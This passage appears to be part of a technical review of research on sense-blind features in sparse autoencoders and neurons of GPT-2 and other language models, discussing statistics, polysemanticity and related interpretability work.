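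The calculation of shares, including the 73%, also assumes that the effects of word and meaning are additive, though the order of the averages doesn't depend on this. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the deviation from additivity is below 0.04 in every model and call it small, but in LLaMA-2-70B the whole gap between different senses and synonyms is only 0.041.

All four kinds of pair, including same-sense uses and unrelated words, were least similar in the middle layers. Like the word-order control of Scott and colleagues, this suggests that the large distances between senses in those layers may have little to do with sense.

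### Autoencoder features that ignore sense

Ait Hou and Hwa then examined published autoencoders for GPT-2. For each word, they counted a feature as active if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for either sense. They called it sense-blind if it fired for both senses and its average activations for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation. Between 18% and 32% of the active features in each layer were sense-blind in the autoencoder with about 32,000 features, and one four times larger gave similar results:

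| GPT-2 layer | 32,000 features | 128,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

For Pythia-410M, the range was 19% to 36%.

These percentages are approximate because each sense has only about ten sentences, which makes the standard error of the difference roughly 0.45 standard deviations. A feature that ignores sense would fail to be labelled sense-blind about a quarter of the time, and one whose activations truly differ by a full standard deviation would be labelled sense-blind about one time in eight.

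If superposition were the cause, with features sharing space for lack of room, a fourfold larger autoencoder should have reduced the percentages. It didn't, which counts against that explanation but doesn't show that the features detect words regardless of meaning. Some may fail to distinguish senses only because the clue came after the word, and a larger autoencoder couldn't fix that.

The paper's most striking example is feature 5132 in layer 8, which is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "win". An automatic labelling program described it as responding to intensifying adjectives and adverbs about sound or scale. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form, but a feature that responds to so many words, and fires on 47.5% of all inputs, can't be identifying any one of them. It looks more like the "any noun" row in the table of feature types, a feature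 so general that sense makes no difference to it. The automatic label is clearly wrong, but the example shows that sense-blind features include more than word detectors. Counting the word detectors would require checking that each feature stays inactive for other words.

They did make that check for neurons. Without using sense labels, they picked out form detectors, which are neurons that respond consistently to one word and much less to others. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these were sense-blind and only 0.1% strongly distinguished the word's senses.

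### How much polysemanticity this explains

Repeated words may partly explain why a standard score flags some neurons as polysemantic. In this dataset, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated such neurons shared a word. The dataset consists of ambiguous words, so the share in ordinary text could be very different. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted the score for shared words, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 of GPT-2 were no longer flagged, and 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a lower bound because they corrected only for the 50 strongest form detectors of each word. However, a shared word can't explain the neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text.

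They also found that the effect of word form is concentrated in a few directions. They averaged the difference between each of 62 words and its synonyms, then found the 20 directions that best captured these differences. Removing those directions from GPT-2's activations cut the gap between different senses and synonyms from 0.119 to 0.047. Part of this drop follows from the method, since removing the directions in which synonyms differ will make synonyms more alike. Finding the directions with one set of words and measuring the gap on another would show how general they are.

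### Defect or word detector?

A language model must keep track of words as well as meanings because it needs the exact word to continue a fixed phrase, quote a name or spell something. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct the model's vectors must therefore use some of its features to represent words. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Token Scale* that training on single tokens rewards capturing details of wording and formatting alongside meaning. They propose training on longer chunks of text instead, and report that the resulting features capture higher-level concepts.

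Features that respond to a single word are common. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76% of the features it examined were activated by a single token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) treats features for one word and its inflected forms as a class worth studying, because anyone can use the vocabulary to check whether such a feature works as expected. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of these features are in layer 0, before the model has incorporated much context.

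A feature that fires for every use of "bank" is a problem only if it is mislabeled, for example if someone sees ten examples about loans and labels it "finance". A monitor that relied on that label would raise false alarms on text about rivers, and a researcher who amplified the feature to make a model talk about money might get riverbanks as well. Ait Hou and Hwa recommend checking whether the examples that activate a feature most strongly all contain the same word and, if they do, testing the feature on that word's other senses.

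Their evidence that the distinction matters in practice is mixed. In one experiment, they replaced the activations of selected GPT-2 neurons with average values and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well. Each group had 142 neurons:

| Neurons replaced | Change on sentences with sense A | Change on sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
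| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Neurons selective for sense B clearly mattered more for that sense. The evidence for sense A is much weaker, because replacing random neurons changed the score by a similar amount in the other direction.

Another experiment edited GPT-2's predictions for one sense of a word and measured the side effects on the other sense. Limiting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised a selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, a statistically significant but small improvement.

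Sense-blind neurons may also contain information about word sense. For the 20 CoarseWSD nouns, classifiers trained on GPT-2's most selective neurons were right 89.8% of the time, and classifiers trained on sense-blind neurons were right 83.6% of the time. Always choosing the most common sense is right 66.5% of the time on that dataset's own test sentences. Many neurons whose responses each differ slightly between senses can together separate those senses well, and the same could be true of autoencoder features. A count of sense-blind features is therefore weak evidence of whether the whole set of features preserves a word's sense.

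The number of jobs a neuron appears to have also depends on whether researchers look at its inputs or its effects. This matters more now that neurons are again a serious alternative to autoencoder features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for prompts about a password-cracking tool and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Across the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

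Whether a neuron appears to detect a word or a meaning can also change during training. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata followed a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither string. At the start, a synonym control would have classed it as a spelling detector. By the end, it responded to two wordings of the same idea, as a concept detector should, but it also still responded to the original letters.
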